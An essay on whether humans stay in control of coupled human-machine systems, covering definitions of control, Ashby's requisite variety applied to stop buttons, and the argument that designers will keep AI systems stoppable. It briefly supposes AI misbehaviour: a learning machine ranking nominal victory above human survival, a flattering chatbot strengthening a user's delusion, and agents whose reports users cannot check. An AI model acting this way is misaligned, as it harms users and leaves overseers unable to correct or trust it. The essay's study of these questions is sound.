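# Whether humans stay in control of the human-machine systems they help design

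## People and machines joined in one system

A coupled system is a person or group of people and a machine that act jointly, with the outputs of each continually feeding into the other. Examples are an airline crew with its flight computer and a programmer working through an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself. The human part of a coupled system is called its biological component, and the machine part is called its artificial component. Since about 1950, mathematicians, psychologists and engineers have asked whether the human part will stay in control as the machine part becomes more capable. A common answer is that it will, because people design these systems and want machines they can stop.

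### The feedback loop

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point, so what a system does now affects what it does next. An unaided person has a short loop in which she senses something, decides, acts, and senses the result. A machine can enter this loop where she senses and where she acts. In *Intelligence Augmentation*, a talk on making people smarter with machines, Tyler describes one that preprocesses part of what the person senses and post-processes what the person does.

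In the enlarged loop, instruments measure the state of the world, and the machine selects and arranges some of the measurements. The person sees that selection, decides what to do, and gives a command. The machine turns the command into a more detailed action, alters it, or blocks it. The instruments then measure how the world has changed. The machine can play an active part in both sensing and acting. As Tyler points out, it can highlight likely answers and risks for the person, and it can detect and correct a mistaken action.

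The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a physical example in *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface dates from 1963. A man has lost a hand at the wrist, but most of the muscles that moved it survive in his forearm and still produce electrical signals when he contracts them. Electrodes pick up these signals, circuits amplify and combine them, and motors move an artificial hand. Engineers in Russia had already made such hands, and some amputees had gone back to work with them. Wiener wanted to send signals back to the man as well. Pressure gauges in the artificial fingers would drive vibrators on the skin of the stump, and he would learn to read the vibrations as touch.

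In a loop like this, neither the person's behavior nor the machine's can be understood alone. The person's decision depends on what the machine passed on to her, which depends on what she commanded a moment earlier.

A carpenter and a hammer also form a kind of loop, since the carpenter watches the nail and adjusts the next blow, but the hammer selects nothing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) borrowed the phrase "mechanically extended man" for older systems in which the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. An ordinary computer can be nearly as passive. According to *A Closed Loop Perspective on Symbiotic Human Computer Interaction*, this is because the user can examine the computer, but the computer registers nothing of the user's inner state, so it can't anticipate or adapt.

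The difference between a tool and a partner is a matter of degree. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) sorts human-AI combinations into three classes. In instrumental hybrids, the person picks from the machine's small repertoire, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. In co-operative hybrids, such as a person collaborating with a language model, both sides have a wide range of behavior of their own, and someone has to keep the two ranges compatible. In integrated hybrids, the coupling is so tight that perception, control and decision-making are spread over both parts. The classification is conceptual and not based on measurements, and the same equipment can fit it differently depending on how people use it. A programmer who checks every edit a coding agent makes is using something close to a tool. If she accepts whatever the agent produces and lets its summaries determine her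 next request, she is no longer using it simply as a tool, though she may not have noticed the change.

### Three small systems and a large one

In a modern airliner, computers process the instrument readings the pilot sees and interpret the pilot's control inputs. Many such aircraft also have envelope protection, a subsystem that keeps the aircraft within safe speeds, angles and loads. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of halting AI agents, cites a description of it as having "the authority to take over control of the aircraft from the flight crew." The aircraft therefore sometimes does not follow the pilot's input, which may well save everyone on board.

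The programmer and the agent work in a loop, communicating through text. She asks for a feature in a sentence or two. The agent reads files, changes code, runs tests and reports back, and she decides what to ask for next. The machine plays a large part in both acting and reporting. It makes hundreds of choices to carry out her short request, and if she reads only the report, she sees only what the agent chose to include.

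The patient has a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. According to a contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), implants that write signals had relieved the symptoms of tens of thousands of people with Parkinson's disease. An implant that sends pulses on a fixed schedule receives no signals from the brain. If it also reads the brain's activity and adjusts its pulses in response, person and machine act on each other in the circular way that Şahinol describes in a chapter on cyborgs. Unlike the pilot's computer, which stands between her and the aircraft, the implant acts on the organ the patient would use to decide to switch it off.

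A firm can be a coupled system too. Managers use figures compiled by software to set targets, and other software turns those targets into prices, schedules and orders. Customers and staff respond, and their responses become next month's figures. Solé and colleagues describe a similar loop at the scale of a society, where AI systems increasingly shape institutional decisions and shared beliefs, which in turn shape the goals people set for the next AI systems.

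It is uncertain how far the analogy holds, and a result about pilots may not apply to a country. Wiener thought it justified to compare the body politic with an individual body, but warned that economic life is a game whose rules change in important ways every ten years or so. He wanted ideas about control tested in engineering and biology before anyone applied them to "so formless a field."

### Where the question comes from

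In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) considered what would follow if a machine could think better than people do. He suggested, without arguing that it would work, that people might keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments." Even then, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled."

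Nine years later the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped for much closer contact between people and computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he complained that computers were too remote. A commander who had to formulate a problem today, see a programmer tomorrow and wait a week for the answer would get it after the battle was over. Licklider had also kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into comparable form. Machines could do most of that. In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

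Licklider writes that people will set the goals, "at least in the early years." Earlier in the paper, he concedes that machines alone will dominate thinking in the distant future, and he guesses that the period of partnership might last 15 years, or 10, or 500. He is describing human leadership as a phase, and nothing in the design of the partnership ensures that it will last.

Two months after Licklider's paper, Wiener (1960) warned about the same kind of joint enterprise in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that disaster is likely wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other are coupled" for a common purpose and communicate that purpose incompletely. He illustrated this with a W. W. Jacobs horror story in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death, because nobody had specified that the son should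 survive. Wiener therefore concluded that if people can't interrupt a machine in time, for instance because it is too fast for them, they had better make sure its purpose is the one they really have.

Licklider and Wiener agree more than they appear to. Licklider wanted a person in the loop at every step, and Wiener later saw the same involvement as a safeguard: when people pursue a goal in stages, "the feedback goes through us," and they can turn back. The danger grows when the feedback stays inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end. On this view, tight coupling should help, because it gives the person more chances to correct the machine.

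Tight coupling between a person and a machine sometimes speeds up errors instead of corrections. Solé and colleagues divide integrated hybrids into regulated systems, in which the person can still monitor and constrain the whole, and dysregulated ones, in which the coupling is just as tight but the human feedback has weakened. Their example of a dysregulated system is a user so attached to a flattering chatbot that each exchange strengthens a delusion. *The Law of Stop* reports a similar point from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who argue that lawmakers assume adding a human to a machine combines the best of both, when the hybrid "can exacerbate the worst of each."

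### Which humans

"Will humans stay in control?" combines three questions with different answers: whether a particular user is in control, whether some human is, and whether humanity as a whole is.

When envelope protection overrides a pilot, the pilot is not in control of the aircraft's pitch. Other humans may be, in the sense that engineers chose the limits and an airline chose to fly the aircraft. Similarly, where operators lack the time, knowledge or skill to override a system, University of York guidance on the safety of autonomous systems places human control in the earlier decision to allow or prevent its operation. This is real control, but more limited than a driver's, because whoever decides must rely on what they know beforehand. The same distinction applies to the patient if a clinician can adjust the implant and the patient cannot.

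Users can each control their own machines without humanity controlling the whole system. Every firm in a market might be able to halt its own trading software at will, and still no firm could halt the market. People can also control a system that its users cannot, as when a regulator grounds a type of aircraft that its pilots could not override. Turing's remark was about the species, while Licklider mostly had one person at one computer in mind. Much later argument slides from the individual user to the species, treating a worker's ability to stop a factory machine with a button as reassurance about the human future.

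### What "helped design" changes

In 1960, Wiener doubted that even people who had designed every piece of a system would know what they had put in it. Checkers programs then adjusted the weights they gave different features of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of working and training they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener wrote that such techniques leave the designer without an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. He therefore rejected the popular assumption that a machine people have made "must remain continually subject to man." Arthur Samuel, who had written such a checkers program at IBM, soon disputed Wiener's view in print.

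Machines have since taken on much more of the design work than tuning weights. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines. Good added that people would then have no need to invent anything more, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," which means that people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself.

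Less dramatic cases already exist. Solé and colleagues count AI design tools, human experimenters and laboratory robots as parts of the extended system that produces xenobots, small living robots built from animal cells. Similarly, when a programmer asks an agent to write a control program with an emergency stop, the agent creates the stop. If she doesn't test it, she is relying on the agent's report that it works.

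### The designer argument

The designer argument is that people design coupled systems and have strong reasons to want systems they can stop, so they will keep them stoppable and the human part will stay in control.

There is plenty of evidence that some designers want humans to stay in control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) holds that good design can deliver high automation and high human control together, and rejects the view that more of one must mean less of the other. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends that designers of smart factories let administrators halt the AI's control of equipment with a single click. These recommendations don't show whether the companies that build the systems follow them.

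To reach its conclusion, the argument must also show that whoever decides what to build wants a stop enough to pay for it, that the stop works even when the machine part of the system can influence whether it works, and that people are able to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that intervention protects people only if those responsible can tell that something is going wrong, can still act in time, and have a control that actually halts or limits the machine. It also notes that an organization may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterward. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), people tend to avoid pressing an emergency stop and let the process run, because stopping can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart.

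Being able to stop a system is not enough to control it, if control means the ability to set attainable goals for the system and reliably achieve them. A passenger who can pull the emergency brake can stop a train but can't choose where it goes. The argument needs either a reason why people who can stop the system can also steer it, or a more modest conclusion. It should also be clear whose control is meant, since the designers whose wishes the argument relies on are often not the people using the system, and neither group is humanity as a whole.

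## What it means for the human part to be in control

When a flight computer overrides a pilot in a steep dive, she loses something she would probably call control. But she still chose the destination and can switch off some of the automation, and the aircraft is doing roughly what she would want if she had time to think. Whether she is in control depends on which of these facts matters most, and the leading definitions of control differ on that.

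### Driving a thing into the state one wants

The simplest definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. A person controls a desk lamp because she can turn it on or off as she likes, but she doesn't control the weather, even if she can forecast it well. A doesn't have to be acting on B at the moment. A driver controls a car that is rolling straight ahead because she could turn the wheel. She doesn't need to be able to make the car fly, since flying isn't one of its normal states.

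What it means for the human part to be in control depends almost entirely on what "can" means. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), complained that Dennett never made his ideas concrete enough for a robot to use. He preferred an account that he and Patrick Hayes had published in 1969, which treats the world as a network of automata, simple machines that change state when they receive signals. In this account, automaton 1 can put automaton 3 in state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals on automaton 1's output lines would do this, whether or not automaton 1 will actually send it. Including a deadline improves the definition, because a pilot who needs ten seconds to level an aircraft doesn't control it in any useful sense if it will hit the ground in five.

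A suitable sequence of signals may exist, though, without anyone knowing what it is. In McCarthy's sense of "can", a thief can open any combination lock within a minute, because some series of turns opens it. Wiener made a similar point about machines by comparing their owners to patients with locomotor ataxia. These patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but they can't stand up because they can't sense what position their bodies are in. Someone who has a working off switch but doesn't know what the machine is doing has a similar problem.

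### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what the controller wants to achieve rather than by the thing she controls. Control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and a goal doesn't count if its outcome is a foregone conclusion. In one example, a farmer who can't cook goes hungry after a great harvest, so he controls his field but not whether he eats. The sunrise is reliable, but nobody controls it, because it would happen anyway. Nobody controls a fair lottery either, including the people who win it, because nobody can win it reliably.

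The paper lists four requirements for control, and a heating system illustrates most of them. A homeowner who wants her room at 20°C must be able to set that goal and change it later. The system needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so a thermometer reads the temperature, a thermostat decides whether the room needs heat, the heater responds, and the thermometer reads again. It also needs requisite variety, the capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. A heater that copes with a mild autumn but fails in a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a powerful heater whose thermometer takes one reading a year.

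The remaining requirement is that the goals of any subsystems are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. This matters a great deal when the parts have goals of their own, though hardly at all for a thermostat. A delivery company that wants its parcels to arrive on time needs drivers whose goals fit that aim where they affect deliveries. A driver's goal of learning the guitar in the evenings doesn't affect deliveries, so it doesn't need to match the company's goals.

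Chin and colleagues also distinguish a system's intrinsic variety (what it can do) from its effective variety (what it will do). Only effective variety counts toward control. If a factory's staff would never press the emergency stop, the button adds to the factory's intrinsic variety but not its effective variety.

One problem with this definition is that people can satisfy it by wanting less. Suppose a worker gradually learns to want only what her software already delivers. She achieves nearly all her goals, so she seems to be in control. Chin and colleagues can partly answer this, because they count an inability to change one's goals as a loss of control. But then we have to ask what would happen if she set different goals, as well as whether she achieves the ones she has.

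### Answering to human reasons

In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and several governments called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws one from the philosophy of moral responsibility. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go out and help a stranger in the street, and still be unable to go. Her reasons don't control her behavior, even though her own mind causes it. The paper treats a machine as part of the process by which people act, and asks whether that larger process responds to reasons and is their own.

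Their tracking condition is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. Good results so far don't prove that it does. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was relying on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs contained snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. To know whether a system tracks human reasons, one has to know what it would do if the facts or the reasons changed.

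Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person understands both, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

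On this account, putting a person in the loop isn't enough. Her whole job might be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on," a phrase Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Horowitz and Scharre. It isn't strictly necessary either, because the system can track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's. A self-driving car that won't exceed the speed limit for an impatient passenger may be under good human control. That is sensible for traffic, but it means a coupled system can pass both tests while the person inside it has very little say.

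### Stopping, steering and setting goals

A person can control a system by stopping it, steering it, or setting its goal. On a cargo ship, the engineer can cut the engine, the helmsman can choose the heading, and the owner can choose the port. Someone who can only stop a system chooses between continuing and halting, while someone who steers it chooses among many courses of action. The goal determines which outcome the steering is for. A person can have one of these powers without the others. A pilot at cruising altitude can steer the plane but can't stop it. A factory worker with an emergency button can stop the line but can't change what it makes.

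It helps to grade control on more than one scale. Kearns, in *Control*, distinguishes its effectiveness, fineness and extent, and gives the example of a tightrope walker who has all three over his body and the rope. He reliably does what he intends, makes very small adjustments, and controls many facts about his position at once. An emergency stop can rate highly on effectiveness and extent, since one press may halt every machine in a building, but it has almost no fineness.

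Repeated stopping can, however, amount to steering. A programmer who rejects an AI agent's drafts until she gets one she likes is steering by veto. A union that keeps a plant shut until management changes its plans is, in a way, doing the same. This only works if rejection is easy enough to repeat and the other party eventually offers something acceptable. If the agent keeps producing variations on the same bad idea, the programmer's veto only prevents harm.

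### Ashby's law and the stop button

The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby worked out how much a controller can achieve with a limited set of responses. He introduced the problem as a game, in a passage reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 12* (2020). Two players, D and R, use a table of letters that both can see. D picks a row, then R sees the choice and picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*. D stands for disturbances from the world, and R for the regulator that must respond to them.

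Suppose there are eight equally likely disturbances and each needs a different response, so that no letter appears twice in the same column. With eight suitable columns, R could get an *a* every time. But suppose R has only two, "run" and "stop":

| Disturbance | Result of running | Result of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | b | f |
| 3 | c | g |
| 4 | d | h |
| 5 | e | a |
| 6 | f | b |
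| 7 | g | c |
| 8 | h | d |

If R runs the system against disturbances 1 to 4 and stops it against 5 to 8, the results are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each of them twice. R can't reduce the results to fewer than four kinds, because it has to use at least one of its two responses against four or more of the eight disturbances, and no letter repeats within a column. If only *a* is acceptable, R can get it only against disturbances 1 and 5, a quarter of the time.

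*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) the variety of the results. K is the variety absorbed by passive buffering, such as a thick wall that absorbs changes in outdoor temperature. Measured in bits, eight disturbances have a variety of 3 and two responses have a variety of 1. Without buffering, the results therefore have a variety of at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four kinds of result. Doubling the number of responses can at best halve the number of kinds of result.

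A stop button alone looks like poor control in the table because the table assumes that stopping has a different result against each disturbance, which often isn't true. The assumption is about right for an aircraft, because shutting down the engines over a runway, a mountain range or an ocean leads to very different endings. It is wrong for an elevator with good brakes, because stopping leaves the car standing still in the shaft whether the fault is excessive speed, a jammed door or a broken sensor. Every entry in the "stop" column is then the same letter, and the operator can reduce all eight disturbances to one kind of result with a single response, without knowing which fault occurred. A safe halted state has much the same effect as the K in the formula.

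A person with only a stop button can keep a system safe, provided that it has a safe halted state and reaches it in time, but she can't make the system do its job. For example, if an elevator left to itself deals correctly with one disturbance in eight, then during faults its operator can protect all the passengers but deliver only about an eighth of them to the floor they wanted. By Chin and colleagues' definition, she controls the goal of keeping everyone safe but not the goal of getting them upstairs.

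One way around Ashby's limit is to make several decisions over time. Three run-or-stop decisions in a row make eight possible sequences, so if trouble develops slowly and the sequences have different effects, a two-way switch might be enough to handle eight disturbances. This is why the programmer's repeated veto works as well as it does.

The other is to let the machine part supply the variety. A thermostat responds to each gust of wind for a homeowner, who only has to control the thermostat. tsvibt (2022) calls this transmission: X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. Most control over capable machines has to work this way, since the person can't match every disturbance herself. But her control then depends on alignment, and Chin and colleagues argue that there is often a trade-off between variety and alignment. A delivery company that gives its drivers complete discretion lets them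 handle more surprises, but also gives them more opportunities to act against its wishes. Adding rules to prevent that usually leaves the drivers able to handle fewer surprises.

### The Greek slave, the obedient driver and the reverse centaur

Wiener saw the same tension in slavery. He granted that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but he also thought it self-contradictory. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together." Wiener supposed that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

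He offered this as a guess and cited no actual slave, but it is easy to imagine. The Greek would read the incoming letters, report their contents, explain the options and draft the replies. The Roman would then give the order the Greek expected.

By Dennett's definition, the Roman controls the Greek, since he can send him anywhere or sell him. But the Greek may also control the Roman, if he can lead the Roman to any decision he likes. The definition allows this because it places no condition on where the controller's wants come from. Chin and colleagues' definition has a similar problem. The Roman sets goals and achieves them, so he counts as in control unless goals the Greek planted don't count as his own.

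Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the clearest answer, comparing a system that fails the tracing condition to a person who has been manipulated or brainwashed, whose behavior responds to someone else's reasons rather than her own. The comparison seems to fit the Roman, but it needs a way to tell a manipulator from a good adviser, who also changes what people want. A plausible test is whether the Roman would still stand by his decision if he learned how the Greek had led him to it. The Roman could stop the Greek by dismissing him tomorrow, but that power doesn't help him because he sees no reason to use it.

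Suppose a driver chooses her destination and steers the car, but follows her navigation app at every turn. She may have full control over the route or none, depending on what she would do if the app sent her onto a flooded road, or if she felt like taking the coast road instead. If she would ignore the app, the route still depends on her reasons, and she has delegated the work much as a taxi passenger does. If she would follow the app into the water, she has lost control of the route.

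The writer Cory Doctorow gives a less subtle and probably more common example. His *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* defines a centaur as a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur as a machine that uses a person as its assistant. He counts himself as a centaur when he drives. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI*, he loves the system that warns him when he drifts out of his lane, and he can turn it off at any time. He contrasts himself with the driver of an Amazon delivery van. Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026) lists other examples from his book, including a warehouse worker who gets no breaks for food or the bathroom and a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code.

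The warehouse worker controls the box in her hands by any definition, and she may have an emergency stop within reach, but she can't set the pace or decide what the work is for. The programmer has the formal power to reject any code, but if more arrives than she can read, her approval becomes the reflexive button-pressing that Horowitz and Scharre described.

Unlike the Roman, both of them probably know that they are not in control. Managers are in control, not the machine, because they bought the software and chose the targets, and they can change either. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* reports that for Doctorow the defining question about a new technology is whom it serves and whom it subjects. In the warehouse, the humans who control the coupled system are not the ones who form its human part.

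### Whose control, and at what level

Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to a particular person or group and to a level of goals. In their example, a delivery company sets a driver's route and schedule, and the driver decides how to handle the truck and unload the parcels. The company doesn't control his steering and doesn't need to. Likewise, a shepherd with a dog can move the flock where he wants it without controlling each sheep. Sometimes giving up control over lower-level goals even helps achieve higher-level ones, which the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox. For example, a manager who dictates how researchers approach a hard problem may get a worse solution than one who lets them choose their own approach.

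A user can lose control over details and keep it over goals. A programmer who lets an agent name the variables has given up nothing she cares about. Keeping control over details while losing it over goals is more worrying, and it is harder to notice because a person who is busy with details feels in charge. A van driver can control every movement of the steering wheel while software determines where he goes, in what order and how fast. A programmer might check every line of code while the agent's suggestions for the next feature gradually determine what the product is.

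People can also lose control without anyone or anything else gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people generated with AI. The judges become less able to reach just verdicts, even though no AI system has taken control of the courts.

Chin and colleagues also summarize the philosopher Sven Nyholm's 2022 argument that control has several dimensions and is not always good. Control can be direct or indirect, and more or less robust to changes in circumstances. A patient who has to ask her clinic to adjust her brain implant has indirect control over it, and that control isn't very robust if the clinic closes at weekends. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people often isn't, with slavery as the extreme case. This affects how we judge Wiener's example, since most readers would be glad if the Greek was managing his master.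 Vacek replied to Nyholm in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI systems is still desirable. That seems reasonable as long as the machines are not beings that it is wrong to control, though humans could still do terrible things with a machine they control.

### Whether a tightly coupled system has a controller at all

All of this assumes that we can tell the controller from what it controls. Andy Clark and David Chalmers cast doubt on that in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address where someone else would recall it. They argued that if the notebook is always with him and he trusts it automatically, it plays the role of memory and is part of his mind. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark went further and described the self as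 a loose coalition of processes in the brain, body and technology that share control. If that is right, it may make little sense to ask whether the human part controls the machine part, because both are parts of the same self.

The view gets some support from how the mind works without machines. As the philosopher Ismael explains it, Dennett holds that the brain and body form a self-organizing system, in which separate subsystems produce coordinated behavior without a central supervisor. Evolution similarly produces the appearance of design without a designer. On this account, a person has no central controller for a machine to displace.

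Even when no single part controls a system, one part's goals can prevail over another's. No party runs a coalition government alone, but we can still tell which party got its way on taxes. We can ask the same question about any coupled system whose parts have goals that can conflict. Solé and colleagues use the word "humanbot" for a person and an AI system that are tightly coupled but remain distinct agencies. Otto's notebook has no goals that could conflict with his. Suppose he replaces it with an app whose maker earns money by sending people past certain shops. Otto wants the shortest way to the museum, and the maker wants him to take a detour. After a few hundred trips, it should be fairly clear from his routes whose goals prevail, whether or not the app counts as part of Otto's mind.

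This test has the same weakness as the definitions challenged by the Greek slave example. If the machine part changes what the person wants, as a brain implant that affects mood might, the conflicts disappear and the person seems to win every time. One could compare the person's present goals with those she had before the coupling, or with those she would have if she understood how the machine had influenced her. These comparisons can give opposite answers. For example, a patient whose implant has lifted a long depression wants things she didn't want before, but she may understand exactly why and be grateful.

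## The argument that designers will keep the system stoppable

Before a patient receives a brain implant, somebody decides whether it will have an off switch and who will hold it. The designer argument starts from decisions like these. It has five premises:

1. Humans decide how to build the coupled system.
2. They want to be able to stop it.
3. So they build a stop that works.
4. The people in the system will know when to use the stop, and can do so in time and at a bearable cost.
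5. Whoever can stop the system controls it.

If all five are true, humans control the system.

The first four premises are claims of fact, and all four could be true of an elevator while some are false of a trading program. The first three are about designers, and the fourth is about whoever is in the system when something goes wrong. Premise 2 is about motives, so designers' statements are evidence for it, but their spending is better evidence. Premise 3 seems to follow from the first two, but it also assumes that designers know how to build the stop and think it is worth the trade-offs. Designers could want a stop and still not build one, just as most people would like a house that can't burn down but live in one that can.

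Premise 5 is about what "control" means, so no experiment could settle it. If control requires steering, the premise is false, and the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that humans can keep the system from doing serious harm. That conclusion would still matter a great deal, since much of the worry about machines concerns harm.

Someone can find every step of the argument plausible and still doubt its conclusion, because small doubts about each step add up. Suppose each of the four factual premises holds for 90 percent of the systems that satisfy the ones before it. All four then hold for 0.9⁴ of the systems, or about 66 percent, and people can't count on stopping the other third. The 90 percent figure is only an illustration.

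### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Arthur Samuel defended something close to premise 1 in *Science* in September 1960, four months after the journal published Wiener's warning. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) recounts that part of the warning concerned a learning machine in charge of the nuclear button. Wiener thought the machine would probably pursue a nominal victory by following its rules, even at the cost of human survival, and that people might not know when to turn it off until it was too late.

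Samuel answered that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in." In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion.

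In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man." In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) granted that computers had far outgrown what Wiener had expected in the early 1950s. But he still thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and he accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings."

Samuel was right that a machine's aims come from people. If Wiener's machine ranks victory above survival, it does so because of how people defined winning. They are responsible for that definition, and they could have chosen another or required the machine to wait for human approval. Samuel's point is also useful in practice when someone has written the program line by line, because an engineer can check whether the stop command will cut power to a motor by reading the code that handles it.

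This answers Wiener less fully than Samuel thought, because a person can supply the purpose and still state it badly. The couple with the talisman got exactly what they asked for, and it was a disaster because they had asked for the wrong thing.

The reply is weaker for machines that learn, because saying that a programmer "put in" a behavior can mean either that her work caused it or that she intended it. The two mostly coincide in handwritten software, apart from bugs, but they often don't in a learning program. Samuel wrote the rule his checkers program used to adjust its weights, but the games it played determined their values.

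The image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them is a clearer case. Its developers caused it to rely on snow by choosing the photographs and the learning method, but they didn't have to intend this or know about it. Samuel could call the snow rule a "subsidiary" intention because it followed from a procedure that people specified. But that standard is too broad, since it would also mean that a teacher intends every misunderstanding her students take from a lesson.

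Most of a modern AI model's behavior comes from training. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, writes in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that engineers could trace the behavior of traditional software to a specific code path, but nobody can attribute a model's behavior to particular training data or weights. A company that wants a model to halt on command can train it to, but can't confirm by reading the model's weights that it will. Premise 1 is true only in a weaker form. Humans decide how to train the system and what to connect it to, but they have to find out afterward how it behaves.

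### Why a maker would want a stop

The best case for premise 2 relies on self-interest, so it doesn't require designers to be unusually conscientious. A maker needs a way to stop the machine before any customer does. An engineer developing a warehouse robot has to halt it many times a day to fix and adjust it, and a robot she couldn't halt would damage her laboratory. By the time the product is ready to sell, the stop exists, and leaving it in usually costs little. Leaving it out could damage the maker's reputation and lead to expensive lawsuits.

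Customers have similar reasons. A firm that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will want to know what happens if the agent starts paying the wrong people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that doubts about the reliability, security and trustworthiness of agents have become a barrier to adoption. A seller who can relieve those doubts should win business. Some companies now sell control as a product. Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026) advertises Agent 365 as a "control plane" for observing, governing and managing agents.

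The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the commercial argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025): "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organizations give a system more important work only after it has done less important work well, so a system that takes commands too literally should fail long before it can do much damage.

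Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars, where they think safety helped cause companies' success. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and lost its license, which was a large part of why it fell behind. It was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and the outcome was still open.

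The example covers only four companies, and in the clearest case the damage came from losing a license, so it supports the regulatory part of the argument better than the part about customers. It also comes from an industry where failures are easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause. They say market forces were arguably insufficient there and regulators were slow. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for systems that fail suddenly, visibly and in a way that people can trace to one maker. Makers have much less reason to want a way to stop a system that slowly worsens its users' decisions.

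The two expect regulation to fill the gap where markets fall short. They point out that companies in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue against extraordinary measures, such as restricting what companies can release, and for building resilience through more ordinary policy. They also discuss why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. If that reluctance continues, makers will not face some of the pressure that is supposed to keep them careful.

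### The record of safer machines

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks engineers routinely build in safeguards. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he describes AI as a technology like any other, "tested before it is implemented, and constantly tweaked for efficacy and safety." He finds the standard disaster stories self-refuting because they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing how it works. He also advises against building a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" that is always on.

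The historical record gives Pinker's argument considerable support. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transportation accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits a culture of safety, in which governments and engineers used accident statistics to improve regulations, devices and designs.

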